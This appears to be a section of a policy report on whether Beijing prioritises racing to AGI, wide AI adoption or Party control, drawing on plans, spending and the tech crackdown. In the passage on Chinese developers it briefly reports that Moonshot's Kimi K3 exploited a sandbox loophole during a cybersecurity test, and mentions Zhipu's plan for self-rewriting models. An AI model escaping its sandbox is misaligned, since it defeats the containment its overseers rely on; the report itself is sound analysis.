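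Their main example is Wuhan, a city of heavy industry and large universities. In 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the telecoms company Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform there for "autonomously controllable AGI", meaning AGI that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. A year later Peking University opened a second institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist. This institute is building what it calls a large-scale social simulator, which uses data on individuals, groups and public services to fill a virtual city with millions of artificial people, who have values and needs and respond to one another. Officials can then test a policy in the simulator before they introduce it in the real city.

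Hannas and colleagues think the developers' larger aim is general intelligence. It is meant to emerge as the AI helps run the city, learns from how people respond and gets better at running it, which gives it more to learn from. The developers also want to build in values that suit the Party from the start, both to limit what the system does and to motivate it to explore its surroundings. Beijing wants AI that is both capable and obedient, and if this worked, it would not have to choose between the two.

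There is little sign so far that it works. Much of the evidence for the simulator's abilities is its developers' own descriptions, and the uses Zhu listed at its 2024 launch, such as early warning and monitoring people's movements, are ordinary city management. Hannas and colleagues are careful to say "if" the project succeeds. BIGAI is still pursuing the idea, and Caixin Global (2026) describes its current design for agents driven by built-in values, along with a Shanghai incubator for more than 200 start-ups working on what might come after language models. The start-ups work in fields including proteins and railway inspection, a sensible range that doesn't look much like a sprint to AGI.

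Many leading Chinese scientists share Zhu's doubts about language models, as CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* documents. These doubts support the race view less than they seem to, because a government that takes them seriously has less reason to panic about an American lead in language models, even if it has a reason to fund other approaches.

### Why a government might want to be first

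The argument for racing is that a trained model can be copied, so a state with AGI and enough chips could run a huge number of expert workers at once and have them design chips, drugs or weapons. Google DeepMind researchers have estimated that if the number of AGI systems the world could run grew tenfold a year, it would reach 100 million after five years. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, repeated that figure to his staff in July 2026.

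Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos before an American one did, the Party would have had first access to it and could have used it against American infrastructure. The company expects a government to be able to field some new military abilities within weeks of a model acquiring them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also warned of autonomous weapon swarms and AI strategic advisers, a kind of "virtual Bismarck", in an essay summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

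None of this explains why a lead would last. Countries usually copy each other's inventions, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Recursive self-improvement is supposed to make AI different. Suppose that a Chinese laboratory always runs six months behind an American one. If AI improves by the same amount every month, the Chinese model is always worse by the same margin. But if each model speeds up work on the next one, AI improves more in each six months than in the last, and the gap between the two models keeps growing even though the delay stays the same.

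The delay could also lengthen if the leader has more chips. Anthropic argues that more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and that stronger models will increasingly run the experiments themselves. But copying tends to shorten the delay. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones, and a company that releases an open-weight model lets anyone build on its work. A lasting lead therefore requires fast self-improvement and fairly safe secrets. Fast self-improvement looks more plausible than it did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation.

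In the same essay, which argues for slower development, Amodei says that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous for the United States and the world. He argues that Chinese projects would take risks with misaligned AI that American companies try to prevent, and that if nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. China's foreign ministry called this "fearmongering", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

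The education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) gives a more useful reply in *The Race to What?*, asking what China would be leading in, by how much and for how long. Drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers as well as AI, and a better model provides none of these by itself. Bauschard also finds it odd that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but assumes that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. That objection is unfair, since Amodei considers both cases. Bauschard's first point is a good one, and Anthropic partly concedes it, writing that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes President Trump taking the less cautious view that "whoever wins AI wins".

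American companies also gain from this story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how they have used it since 2017 to argue for lighter regulation, military contracts and, in some cases, export controls. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Anthropic also has an interest, because chip controls hold back its Chinese rivals. These motives are a reason to check the companies' claims, but they don't make the claims false.

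The larger problem for the race view is that Amodei's argument concerns what would happen if China led. It is not evidence that China's leaders are trying to reach AGI first, or that they believe whoever did so would keep the advantage. Chinese officials do say that falling behind is dangerous. But Mint's *AI race*, a commentary on both countries' AI industries, reports that the September 2026 framework from China's internet regulator mentions AI's "self-accelerating trend" as something to watch in case it exceeds human control. If officials thought self-improvement would decide the contest, they might be expected to mention the advantage it would bring as well.

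If Beijing did come to believe that AGI would bring a decisive advantage, a large American lead might make Washington feel safe but convince Beijing that it had little time left to act. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI development if it thought American companies were about to reach AGI.

### What Chinese companies say they want

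China's AI companies are much clearer than the government about whether they want to build AGI. DeepSeek aims to create it, a common goal among these companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence.

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.AI abroad, has gone furthest. In his letter to staff of 11 July 2026, Tang announced the "Touch High" project, under which the company will spend two years on research towards AGI instead of pursuing quick revenue. He defines AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, capable of original discoveries on the level of the theory of relativity. The project covers tasks that last for months, large teams of agents, and what Tang calls "fully self training", in which models would produce their own training data and create new knowledge by competing with one another. The system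 would also be able to rewrite its own code inside a secure test environment, so that its progress would no longer depend on how fast human engineers work.

Tang thinks the use of AI to train AI has already taken shape, and guesses that foreign companies want clusters of one or two million chips for this purpose. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, as translated in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*.

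He also wrote that safety was the part of the project he most wanted to stress. The company plans to build ethics, social norms and Chinese law into the model's basic values, and to spend on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan, on understanding how models reach their decisions. That is several times the annualised revenue of its main model platform, which was 1.7 billion yuan in March. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November Tang again called recursive self-improvement a critical route to AGI and said that it created new risks for human oversight.

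Other developers have noticed similar problems. Mint's commentary mentions a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". The commentary also reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox during a cybersecurity test. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, concluded from the American debate about such risks that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged a need for balance.

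These statements are not good evidence of state policy. Tang promises that Zhipu's AI will serve "national strategy", but a founder in his position would be expected to write that whatever the government wanted, and he does not say that any ministry ordered or is funding the project. He also had financial reasons to sound ambitious. Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, and by June investors valued it at more than a trillion Hong Kong dollars. Tang sent the letter three days after some early shareholders became free to sell.

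The best evidence of state pressure at the frontier is a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint (2026). It says that Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match Anthropic's Mythos model, and that Zhipu said in August it had done so. This shows that the government can set a frontier goal for private companies and that a company can meet it quickly. But the goal was one particular skill that an American company had already demonstrated, and a government that only wanted to avoid being defenceless would have done the same. The engineers in the report also describe themselves as catching up, and some regard an AI catastrophe as a distant concern.

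### What the official texts call for

If Beijing has made AGI a top priority, its most authoritative documents should use the term to mean human-level AI. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is ambiguous, so each use needs checking. The table below covers the national texts that Johnson relies on, one of the city plans, and two national texts that he doesn't discuss.

| Text | Issuer | Does the phrase appear? | Likely meaning |
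|---|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, 2017 | State Council | Yes, in an item on mathematical models and theory | Unclear |
| Study session, 2018 | Xi, to the Politburo | No | |
| Meeting, 2023 | Politburo | Yes, briefly | Unclear |
| Measures on "general" AI, 2023 | City of Beijing | Yes, even in the title | Large models in some places, human-like AI in others |
| Study session, April 2025 | Xi, to the Politburo | Not in the passages Johnson quotes | |
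| Meeting on industry, June 2025 | MIIT | Not in the passages Johnson quotes, which have "general large models" | General-purpose, as opposed to industry-specific |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | State Council | Not in the passages Johnson quotes | |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | National legislature | Yes, in one clause | Translators disagree |

Johnson's reading is weakest for the summer of 2025, when he thinks AGI reached the core of national policy. The ministry was distinguishing models for general use from models for particular industries, and if the first kind counts as AGI, so does any ordinary chatbot. On AI Plus, Johnson writes of "AGI-adjacent" abilities and says that the State Council "effectively" made applied AGI a benchmark, which suggests that he had no explicit statement to quote. He is also inconsistent about 2017, since he quotes the phrase from that year's plan but then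 writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not yet use it.

He also leaves out some good evidence. The Politburo's 2023 mention of the phrase carries more authority than any of the city plans, and so does the clause in the Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved five months after his article. As he says, the goal has moved up the hierarchy since 2017, but it is still rare at the top and appears most often in city and provincial programmes, where officials are competing to attract companies.

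Even when "AGI" is translated perfectly, its meaning can be unclear because people define it differently. In *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*, the Chinese scholar Lu (2026) defines it as a general-purpose system that can learn, reason and adapt across different fields, a standard that today's best models arguably meet. Hannas and colleagues require it to match or exceed human skill at most mental tasks, and Tang's definition is far more demanding than theirs. An official who endorses AGI in Lu's sense is therefore not committing to build the kind of system Tang describes.

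Defenders of the race view can reply that a state doesn't need to name its goal. Xi wants China to lead in theory, chips, software and models, and a country that led in all of those would probably get AGI anyway. This is plausible, but it makes the view hard to test. If both frontier research and AI in factories count as steps toward AGI, almost anything Beijing does with AI will seem to confirm that it is racing.

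### Money and computing power

Spending should be a better test than vocabulary of whether Beijing is racing to build AGI, but the figures are poor. Hannas, who has collected Chinese government funding plans for 2024 and 2025 that cover both language models and brain-inspired research, told The Washington Times (2025) that nobody knows exactly how much the country spends on AI research. The National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic science, has published a guide to AGI research in which it requests work on simulated worlds and humanlike learning. Anthropic says that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, but that figure doesn't separate spending on AGI from spending on the much broader effort to replace foreign chips.

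Wuhan's main AI centre had grown to 400 petaflops of computing power by September 2024, and Hubei's media expected the whole city to reach 30,000 petaflops in 2025. One Nvidia H100, an American chip released in 2022, delivers about one petaflop at the precision commonly used in training. If the Chinese figures use the same precision, the centre that hosts Wuhan's "autonomously controllable AGI" has the power of about 400 H100s, and the entire city would have the power of about 30,000. Both are far smaller than the million-chip clusters that Tang describes abroad. That could still be enough if Zhu is right that intelligence needs little data, but if the government were sure of this, it would presumably give him more computing power.

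A crash programme would also concentrate resources, as the American atomic bomb project did, but China's are scattered. Mint's commentary cites Bloomberg Intelligence's count of nearly 1,000 large language models in the country. The state has chosen to let many companies compete, and the Five-Year Plan only proposes to study whether "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters are feasible. A shortage of chips may explain part of this, but the government could still concentrate the chips it has, and there is little public sign that it is doing so. A secret programme is possible, but it would be difficult to hide so many advanced chips and well-known researchers.

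The evidence so far supports a more modest claim than Johnson's or Hannas's. Beijing wants its companies near the frontier, funds several routes to AGI and is comfortable with founders who say they want to build it. But the evidence doesn't show that Beijing considers reaching AGI first worth a national sacrifice.

A few government actions would change this assessment, but more founders promising AGI would barely affect it. The strongest evidence would be a decision to move scarce chips from cloud services and local projects to one or two laboratories for training. A Central Committee or State Council document that defined AGI as human-level and set a date for it would also be strong evidence. So would state funding for Zhipu's work on self-improvement, especially if the government then made the company keep its best models secret.

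The view that Beijing is racing to build AGI would be much harder to defend if regulators stopped a leading Chinese company from letting its models rewrite their own code while American companies continued to do so. It would also be harder to defend if China obtained plenty of advanced chips and used most of them to serve customers, because a chip shortage could then no longer explain why China has no crash programme to build AGI.

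## The view that Beijing wants AI used everywhere more than it wants AGI

Many analysts conclude from the same Chinese plans that Beijing mainly wants AI used in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. They think it can accept Chinese models being some months behind the best American ones, as long as they are good and cheap. In these analysts' view, China's leaders would be glad to have AGI but have not made their strategy depend on it.

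### Why a government might settle for wide use

Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, argues that Chinese policymakers care far more about getting AI into use soon than about AGI. The argument responds to a question that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University put to a panel of experts. Krejsa said that if Xi believed what American laboratories say about AI transforming the economy, he ought to find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable", and asked why it had not done more damage to relations between the two countries. In its headline on the Politburo's April 2025 study session, state television told officials to "maintain an application-oriented approach". Rinehart also quotes ChinaTalk's report on the 2024 session of the legislature, where most delegates regarded AGI as a distant goal, although some had cheered for an AGI moonshot the year before.

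Beijing's calm was decent evidence for this view in May 2025, but it is weaker evidence now. Beijing has since pushed Chinese companies to match Mythos, which a government indifferent to the frontier would not have done. Self-reliance also came ahead of application in the television headline.

Lu calls the American approach a "model-centric path", on which a few large companies concentrate their resources on ever more capable models and expect to set the world's standards by leading. He thinks China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path", on which the state builds computing networks, organises data and opens up places where companies can try AI out, and the country's abilities accumulate as AI spreads. The Americans could lock themselves into one technology and have little room to adjust if it stalls. The Chinese face rising coordination costs, and nobody can predict when their approach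 will produce a breakthrough. Lu nonetheless describes wide use as China's way of reaching AGI rather than an alternative to it.

The best evidence that senior leaders think in these terms comes from He Lifeng, a vice-premier and Politburo member. "In essence, major-country competition is competition in productive forces," he wrote in *People's Daily* in November 2025 (translated in Bishop 2025, *He Lifeng on New Quality Productive Forces*). "Productive forces" is the Marxist term for the labour, tools and know-how an economy uses to produce things. By that standard, a highly capable model that few companies use adds little to a country's strength. But He also wanted "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in core technologies, according to the Taiwanese newspaper China Times, so he was not suggesting that China leave research to the United States.

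In *China's evolving industrial policy for AI*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Chan, Smith and colleagues found that the Chinese state supports AI at every level from chips to applications. They expect this to speed up China's progress, particularly through help with research, talent, computing power and applications. Support spread this widely does not look like a bet on one breakthrough or a decision to neglect the frontier.

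### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding supplied the theory behind this view, although his subject is what makes countries powerful, not what Beijing believes. He explains the theory in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, about his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

Ding begins by distinguishing technologies that mainly change one industry, as electric cars change transport, from those that can change nearly every industry, such as electricity and computers. Economists call the second kind general-purpose technologies. It is difficult for one country to monopolize all the important advances in such a technology, so its rivals can usually get it too. The main difference between them is then how many of their businesses use it. The country that uses it across its whole economy becomes more productive,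 and over several decades the extra growth makes it the leading economic power.

Ding argues that success depends largely on education and training, because a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a factory or a bank more than it needs a few star inventors. He contrasts this with the older "leading sector" theory, in which a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries.

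Ding uses Japan as a cautionary case. In the 1980s it led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and prominent Americans warned that it would take over economic leadership, but its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. Ding compares growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Japan kept up with the United States in the industries that made information technology but fell far behind in those that used it heavily.

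In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews by Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), David Kang questions how much the Japanese case proves. He argues that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States, whereas China is likely to. If Kang is right, Japan might have fallen short however well it had used computers. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory only works in hindsight, because Ding gives no way to tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. He adds that the benefits arrive too late to interest even far-sighted politicians, though this may be less true of the Chinese Communist Party, which sets goals for 2035.

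Ding himself doubts that China will spread AI well. In the book he judges the United States better placed to develop the necessary skills, and he cites Chinese weaknesses in software engineering and in companies' use of technology. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding 2024) had already criticised assessments of China's rise that concentrate on new inventions. He told China Leadership Monitor that the more China returns to Party-led development, the worse it will be at adopting AI on a large scale. Central direction can work for high-speed rail, but small and medium-sized businesses take up a general-purpose technology when the market gives them a reason to. The Soviet Union made pioneering inventions but failed to spread them.

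Citing Ding as evidence of Chinese strategy is also awkward because, in Drezner's summary, Ding thinks China is obsessed with leading sectors, which is almost the reverse of what Rinehart describes. The AI Plus programme came out a year after Ding's book, so Beijing may have changed course, or it may have added a campaign for wide use to its older ambitions.

### AI Plus and what its targets count

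The programme, issued by the State Council (2025), covers six fields.

| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large scientific models, shared datasets, a faster route from discovery to product |
| Industry | AI in product design and manufacturing, farm drones and robots, AI agents in finance, law and logistics |
| Consumption | AI phones and computers, connected cars, household robots, digital assistants |
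| People's livelihoods | Virtual teachers, help with medical diagnosis, care for old people, training in AI skills |
| Governance | City management, official paperwork, disaster warning, policing, monitoring of the internet |
| Global cooperation | Open-source models, help for developing countries, a leading role for the United Nations |

The State Council wants an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It gives no percentage for 2035, but says that by then China should have "fully entered" a new stage of development, with an intelligent economy and a smart society.

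In the Chinese text, both percentages are rates for "applications such as new-generation smart terminals and agents". People often mistake them for the share of companies that use AI, or the share of the economy that depends on it. CSET's translation leaves out "applications such as", which makes the category look narrower than it is. A smart terminal is a device, and elsewhere in the programme the State Council lists cars, phones, computers, robots, home devices and wearables as examples.

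The State Council doesn't say whether it means 70% of people, households, businesses or devices, or whether owning one such device is enough to count. If it is, China could get most of the way to 90% as people replace their old phones, without any factory becoming more productive. Ministries began to apply national standards for defining and grading intelligent terminals only in 2026, after the State Council had set the target, according to China Electronics News (2026).

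Chongqing, a huge city in the south-west, shows how local officials respond to such a target. Its action plan of December 2025 set targets of more than 70% by 2026 and 80% by 2027, ahead of the national schedule. Seven months later, the Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *15th Five-Year Plan for AI Development* (2026) set a target of 90% for 2030 but left the 2025 figure blank, and the city still had to build a statistical system for the intelligent economy.

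Chongqing's plan has thirteen targets. Eleven, including the adoption rate, are classed as expectations, and two are binding. The binding targets require that at most 5% of training data be illegal information and that at least 90% of what models generate pass inspection. Officials in Chongqing therefore risk less by missing the adoption target than by missing the binding ones.

The national government repeatedly emphasizes AI adoption. Its 2026 work report set the goal of a "smart economy" for the first time (World Internet Conference, 2026) and called for smart terminals and agents to spread faster. The report left out the Five-Year Plan's ambiguous phrase about general AI. If annual priorities reveal more about the government's aims than five-year ambitions do, this is one of the better pieces of evidence that Beijing wants widespread use more than AGI.

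### How far AI has spread

Ordinary people in China have taken up AI very quickly. In December 2025 the country had 602 million users of generative AI, or 42.8% of the population, according to official figures in *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025* (Zhang, 2026). A year earlier the share was 17.6%. By the end of June 2026 there were more than 700 million users and the share had passed 50%, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The June figure is an estimate, according to the Chinese version of the story, *China's Generative AI Users Pass 700 Million* (Wang, 2026).

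If the share kept growing by about seven percentage points every six months, it would pass 70% around the end of 2027, in time for the State Council's deadline. But this would not show that China had met the target, because the figures count people who use generative AI, while the target concerns devices, agents and similar applications.

How people use AI matters more for Ding's theory. According to Global Times' *China’s generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026), 76% of the users in the June report ask AI questions, while 32.5% use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. Use of AI office tools more than doubled in a year, which is a better sign for productivity. In the same report, 38.7% of internet users had bought smart devices online within six months, but these included fitness bands and wireless earphones.

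Evidence from businesses is thinner. The consultancy IDC found that more than 60% of leading Chinese companies had begun to build generative AI into core work such as research and customer service, and that many were struggling to control the cost. IDC was urging companies to set up separate AI budgets at the time, so it had some interest in reporting a high number. In January 2026, companies owned by the central government reported more than 1,000 uses of AI, including managing electricity grids and predicting faults, according to Xinhua. The state can order these companies to use AI. None of these figures covers the small and medium-sized firms where Ding expects China to have trouble.

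### The guidelines of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued guidelines on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth driven by research and new technology. The guidelines carry more authority than AI Plus, which the State Council issued alone. Their "core indicator" is a significant increase in total factor productivity, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026). That goal is much harder to meet by selling new phones, and Ding thinks Japan failed on the same measure.

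The item on AI calls for carrying out AI Plus in full, upgrading traditional industries and setting up national bases where companies can test industrial uses. It also calls for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies, and for more computing power. According to Global Times' *China rolls out 19 measures for new quality productive forces* (2026), the leadership elsewhere invokes the "new national system" for mobilising resources and wants capable private companies to lead national research projects. Officials are to judge finished projects by how well their results work in practice. That rule would suit a team making software for steelworks better than one pursuing an uncertain new route to AGI.

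The leadership also told officials to avoid bubbles, blind investment and "swarm-like" rushes into high technology, and said it would hold them accountable for major losses (The Standard, 2026). Xi had warned against bubbles in March 2024, but the threat of accountability goes further, according to *Lianhe Zaobao*. According to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI can change the human race* (2026), Xi warned in January against reckless spending by provinces, after earlier investment had left computing power idle in data centres.

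A local official who reads this warning has a good personal reason not to gamble on AGI, but it is less clear that Beijing has ruled out doing so. The warning is mostly about local governments copying one another's projects, and stopping that could just as easily free money and chips for a large national programme.

### Whether the two aims conflict

Wide use and frontier research mostly help each other. Customers pay for research, and their problems show developers where models fail. Better models are more worth adopting. In AI Plus, the State Council asks for new model architectures, more efficient training and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters as well as smart farms. Chongqing put its adoption target and an AGI research programme in a single plan.

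Spending on computing power doesn't show whether Beijing puts wide use of AI ahead of AGI either. Wang reports that China's AI computing power reached 2,185 exaflops in June 2026 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), up 177% in a year, and that a first cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips had gone into use. Such a cluster can train a new model or answer questions for millions of users, and the published figures don't show how much of its time goes to each.

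Spreading AI use and pursuing AGI compete for chips and engineers. A chip serving customers cannot train the next model at the same time, and an engineer fitting AI to a hospital's records is not looking for better algorithms. Open-weight models spread quickly, but they also give foreign rivals access to a company's work. *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that the balance between control and growth moves in cycles, as leaders revise their view of the economy and of China's technological position. Beijing's present balance between use and research could shift for the same reasons.

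### If AI starts to do AI research

Ding assumes that inventions spread between countries and that their benefits take a long time to arrive. Recursive self-improvement could make both assumptions false, because a country that waits to copy might fall further behind every year. The leading country's AI might also do the work of the engineers Ding considers so important and adapt itself to each business. In their review, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is an exception because its self-replication could drive its own spread. If so, the country with the best models would also lead in using AI within a few years.

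Defenders of the diffusion strategy reasonably reply that even a superb model needs electricity, machines and institutions that are ready for it, and that a country with millions of connected factories could use a new model faster than one without them. Their argument holds only if China can get the model soon enough. Zhipu said it had caught up with Mythos within about four months, which is mildly encouraging for Beijing, but the delay might be longer for broader abilities, or once American models do most of the research.

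As of August 2025, the State Council does not seem to have been planning around a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. AI research could count as another industry in which China should use AI, since science is the first of the six fields in AI Plus. But when the State Council names technologies to develop alongside AI, it lists biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G, not AI research itself.

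Wide use of AI has limits as a source of power. DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) warn in *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* that if Chinese factories keep producing more than people at home will buy, other countries must absorb the surplus and will increasingly resist with tariffs. AI could worsen the problem by making those factories more productive, unless Chinese consumers spend more.

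Rinehart and Lu describe current policy better than those who think Beijing is racing to AGI. AI Plus is mostly about using AI, its only percentage targets are for adoption, and the leadership now wants higher productivity above all. The evidence cannot show that Beijing would give up frontier AI for wide use if it had to choose, because so far it has funded both.

Small administrative decisions may show sooner than speeches whether Beijing puts frontier AI or wide use first. Chongqing offers vouchers to companies that rent computing power, whether they train models or just run them. Beijing would favour the frontier by telling cities to reserve such help for training, and wide use by giving most of it to small businesses that run existing models. Exempting the leading laboratories from the rule that projects must prove themselves in practice would also favour the frontier. Beijing would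 seem committed to wide use if it defined the 70% target strictly, measured it in small firms and made it binding on officials, as Chongqing has done for content. If it instead counts phones and declares success in 2027, it was probably never willing to make sacrifices for wide use.

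## The view that keeping the Party in power comes first

Some analysts think China's leaders want above all to stay in power, and that they judge AI first by how it affects the Party's control of the country. People who think Beijing is racing to AGI, and people who think it wants AI in every factory, tend to assume instead that the leaders mainly want a stronger country.

### How the argument runs

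The argument starts from the claim that the leadership ranks political security above economic growth and relations with other states. Nicholas Bequelin makes the historical case for this in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*. As the private economy grew, Chinese people gained much personal freedom, but the authorities kept strict control of the media, universities and online speech, and never tolerated independent organising.

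In a *New York Times* story carried by Infobae, Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, interpreted Chen Yixin's September essay as a red line before talks with Washington on AI risks. Gao thinks Beijing will never trade political security or control over its data for an international safety agreement.

This view also assumes that AI can both strengthen and weaken Party rule. AI can automate censorship and surveillance, as ASPI's *The Party's AI* (2025) documents. But Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025), quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, describes chatbots as a particular problem because their answers could lead people to question the Party.

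If both premises are right, Beijing should back the AI it can supervise and restrain the AI it cannot, even if this makes Chinese models somewhat less capable. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, write that China has so far viewed model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". Under one rule they describe, developers must check 4,000 items from any collection of training data and reject the whole source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information. This could make models less capable, because a source rejected for political reasons could also contain a lot of useful material.

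Taken strictly, the claim that keeping power comes first means that no amount of growth could make up for any loss of political control. That seems unworkable, since the Party needs growth to pay its police and keep people content. A more sensible version is that the leaders will give up a lot of growth to remove a serious threat to their rule, but not a trivial one. People who hold the view rarely say which version they mean.

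### Who argues this in 2026

The Australian think tank ASPI states this view most bluntly in *New Stop the World*, which announces a podcast episode: "For China's government, AI governance is regime governance." A 2026 article in Lawfare, an American site on law and security, also says that ideological control and regime security are central to what Beijing means by AI safety.

*La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) presents the AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. The piece is Sacha Halter's translation of Chen's essay, with commentary, for the French journal Le Grand Continent. Halter adds that while American executives were calling for a slowdown, the Party worried mostly about its control of the political process. Thorbecke writes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Beijing is more immediately worried about people using AI to tear society apart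 than about rogue agents killing everyone.

Gao, Halter and Thorbecke were all reacting to Chen's essay, so their agreement is narrower than it looks. If they had been reading Vice-Premier He Lifeng on productive forces instead, they might have concluded that Beijing cares most about productivity.

A government that puts the Party first may also develop AI quickly. Watson's *Jetzt hat sogar China Angst vor KI*, a Swiss news article, calls securing the Party's power the leadership's constant goal, but says it is completely wrong to expect Beijing to slow AI research. Party officials believe that foreign powers could humiliate China in the 19th century because it had failed to industrialise, which left its army facing British steam gunboats. A Party that thought only of its own survival might therefore push AI development as hard as any American company.

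### The crackdown on internet companies

Better evidence comes from before ChatGPT. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, said in a Shanghai speech that China could not regulate the future with yesterday's methods. Ant Group, Alibaba's payments and lending affiliate, was about to hold a $37 billion share sale, which would have been the largest in history. Regulators stopped it on 3 November, as Fortune (2021) recounts.

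Over the next two years they acted against much of the consumer internet industry. In February 2021 the government issued antitrust guidelines for online platforms, and in April it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for forcing merchants to sell only on its sites. Officials opened a cybersecurity investigation of DiDi, the main ride-hailing company, right after it listed in the United States. Chinese app stores removed its app, and DiDi later paid a fine of over $1 billion. The government also required tutoring companies to become non-profits, which wiped out most of their industry.

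The Cyberspace Administration of China also wrote its first rules on recommendation algorithms. Singer and Sheehan trace these to a plainly political worry that personalised feeds would push aside state-approved top stories.

#### What it cost

By July 2023 five large companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, had lost about $1.1 trillion in market value since regulators stopped Ant's share sale, according to Inquirer Business' *Beijing's regulatory crackdown wipes $1.1 trillion off Chinese Big Tech* (2023). An opinion article in SCMP, the Hong Kong newspaper, gives a figure of roughly $2 trillion for 13 platform companies. China's internet sector cut about 216,800 jobs between July 2021 and mid-March 2022, according to The Edge Singapore. These totals overstate the damage regulators did, because Covid lockdowns and a property slump hurt the same companies.

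Rong, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, isolate the effect better. They compared 41 industries in which the big platforms were strong with 127 others, for a year before and a year after the February 2021 guidelines, which were supposed to make room for new companies. The two groups had been moving roughly in parallel, and should have continued to do so if the rules made no difference. Instead, the affected industries attracted about 23% fewer venture investments a month, relative to the others, and about 17% fewer new companies (converted from logarithmic coefficients of about -0.27 and -0.19).

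In the affected industries, average monthly investments fell from 3.4 per industry to 3.1, while in the others they rose from 3.8 to 5.2. The gap widened mostly because of growth in the other industries, so investors seem to have moved their money more than withdrawn it, which matters for the argument about control.

#### What Beijing took back

The economy grew by only 3.1% in 2022, and ChatGPT showed that Chinese AI had fallen behind. In January 2023 DiDi started accepting new users again, and a senior bank regulator said the clean-up of the platforms' financial businesses was "basically complete". By July the state planning agency was praising Alibaba and Tencent for their innovation.

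Officials kept much of the power they had gained. Ma's voting rights in Ant had fallen from over 50% to 6.2%, according to Asia Times. Ant had to sell half of its lending business to state companies. State bodies were also taking "golden shares" in private companies. These small stakes can bring a board seat and a say over content.

### Whether control or growth won

The crackdown is weaker evidence that the Party was seeking control if Beijing had other reasons for it. In a forum that DigiChina (2023) held as the campaign was winding down, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University called the idea that the Party simply wanted control "highly incomplete". Creemers asked why Tencent and DiDi had suffered if Ma was the target. Regulators had reasons that would make sense in any country. Officials were nervous about Ant's lending because the collapse of China's online peer-to-peer lenders had cost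 investors, many of them ordinary people, 800 billion yuan. Work on the new data laws had begun in 2018, well before Ma's speech.

Bert Hofman, writing in Fortune, thought that Beijing wanted to move the industry from the consumer internet to "hard tech", which would mean it was choosing one kind of growth over another. Investment figures for 2021 fit that view fairly well. Chinese tech start-ups raised a record $131 billion that year, and the country's semiconductor companies attracted more venture capital than American ones, according to eMarketer's *China's tech startups generated a record $131B in 2021*.

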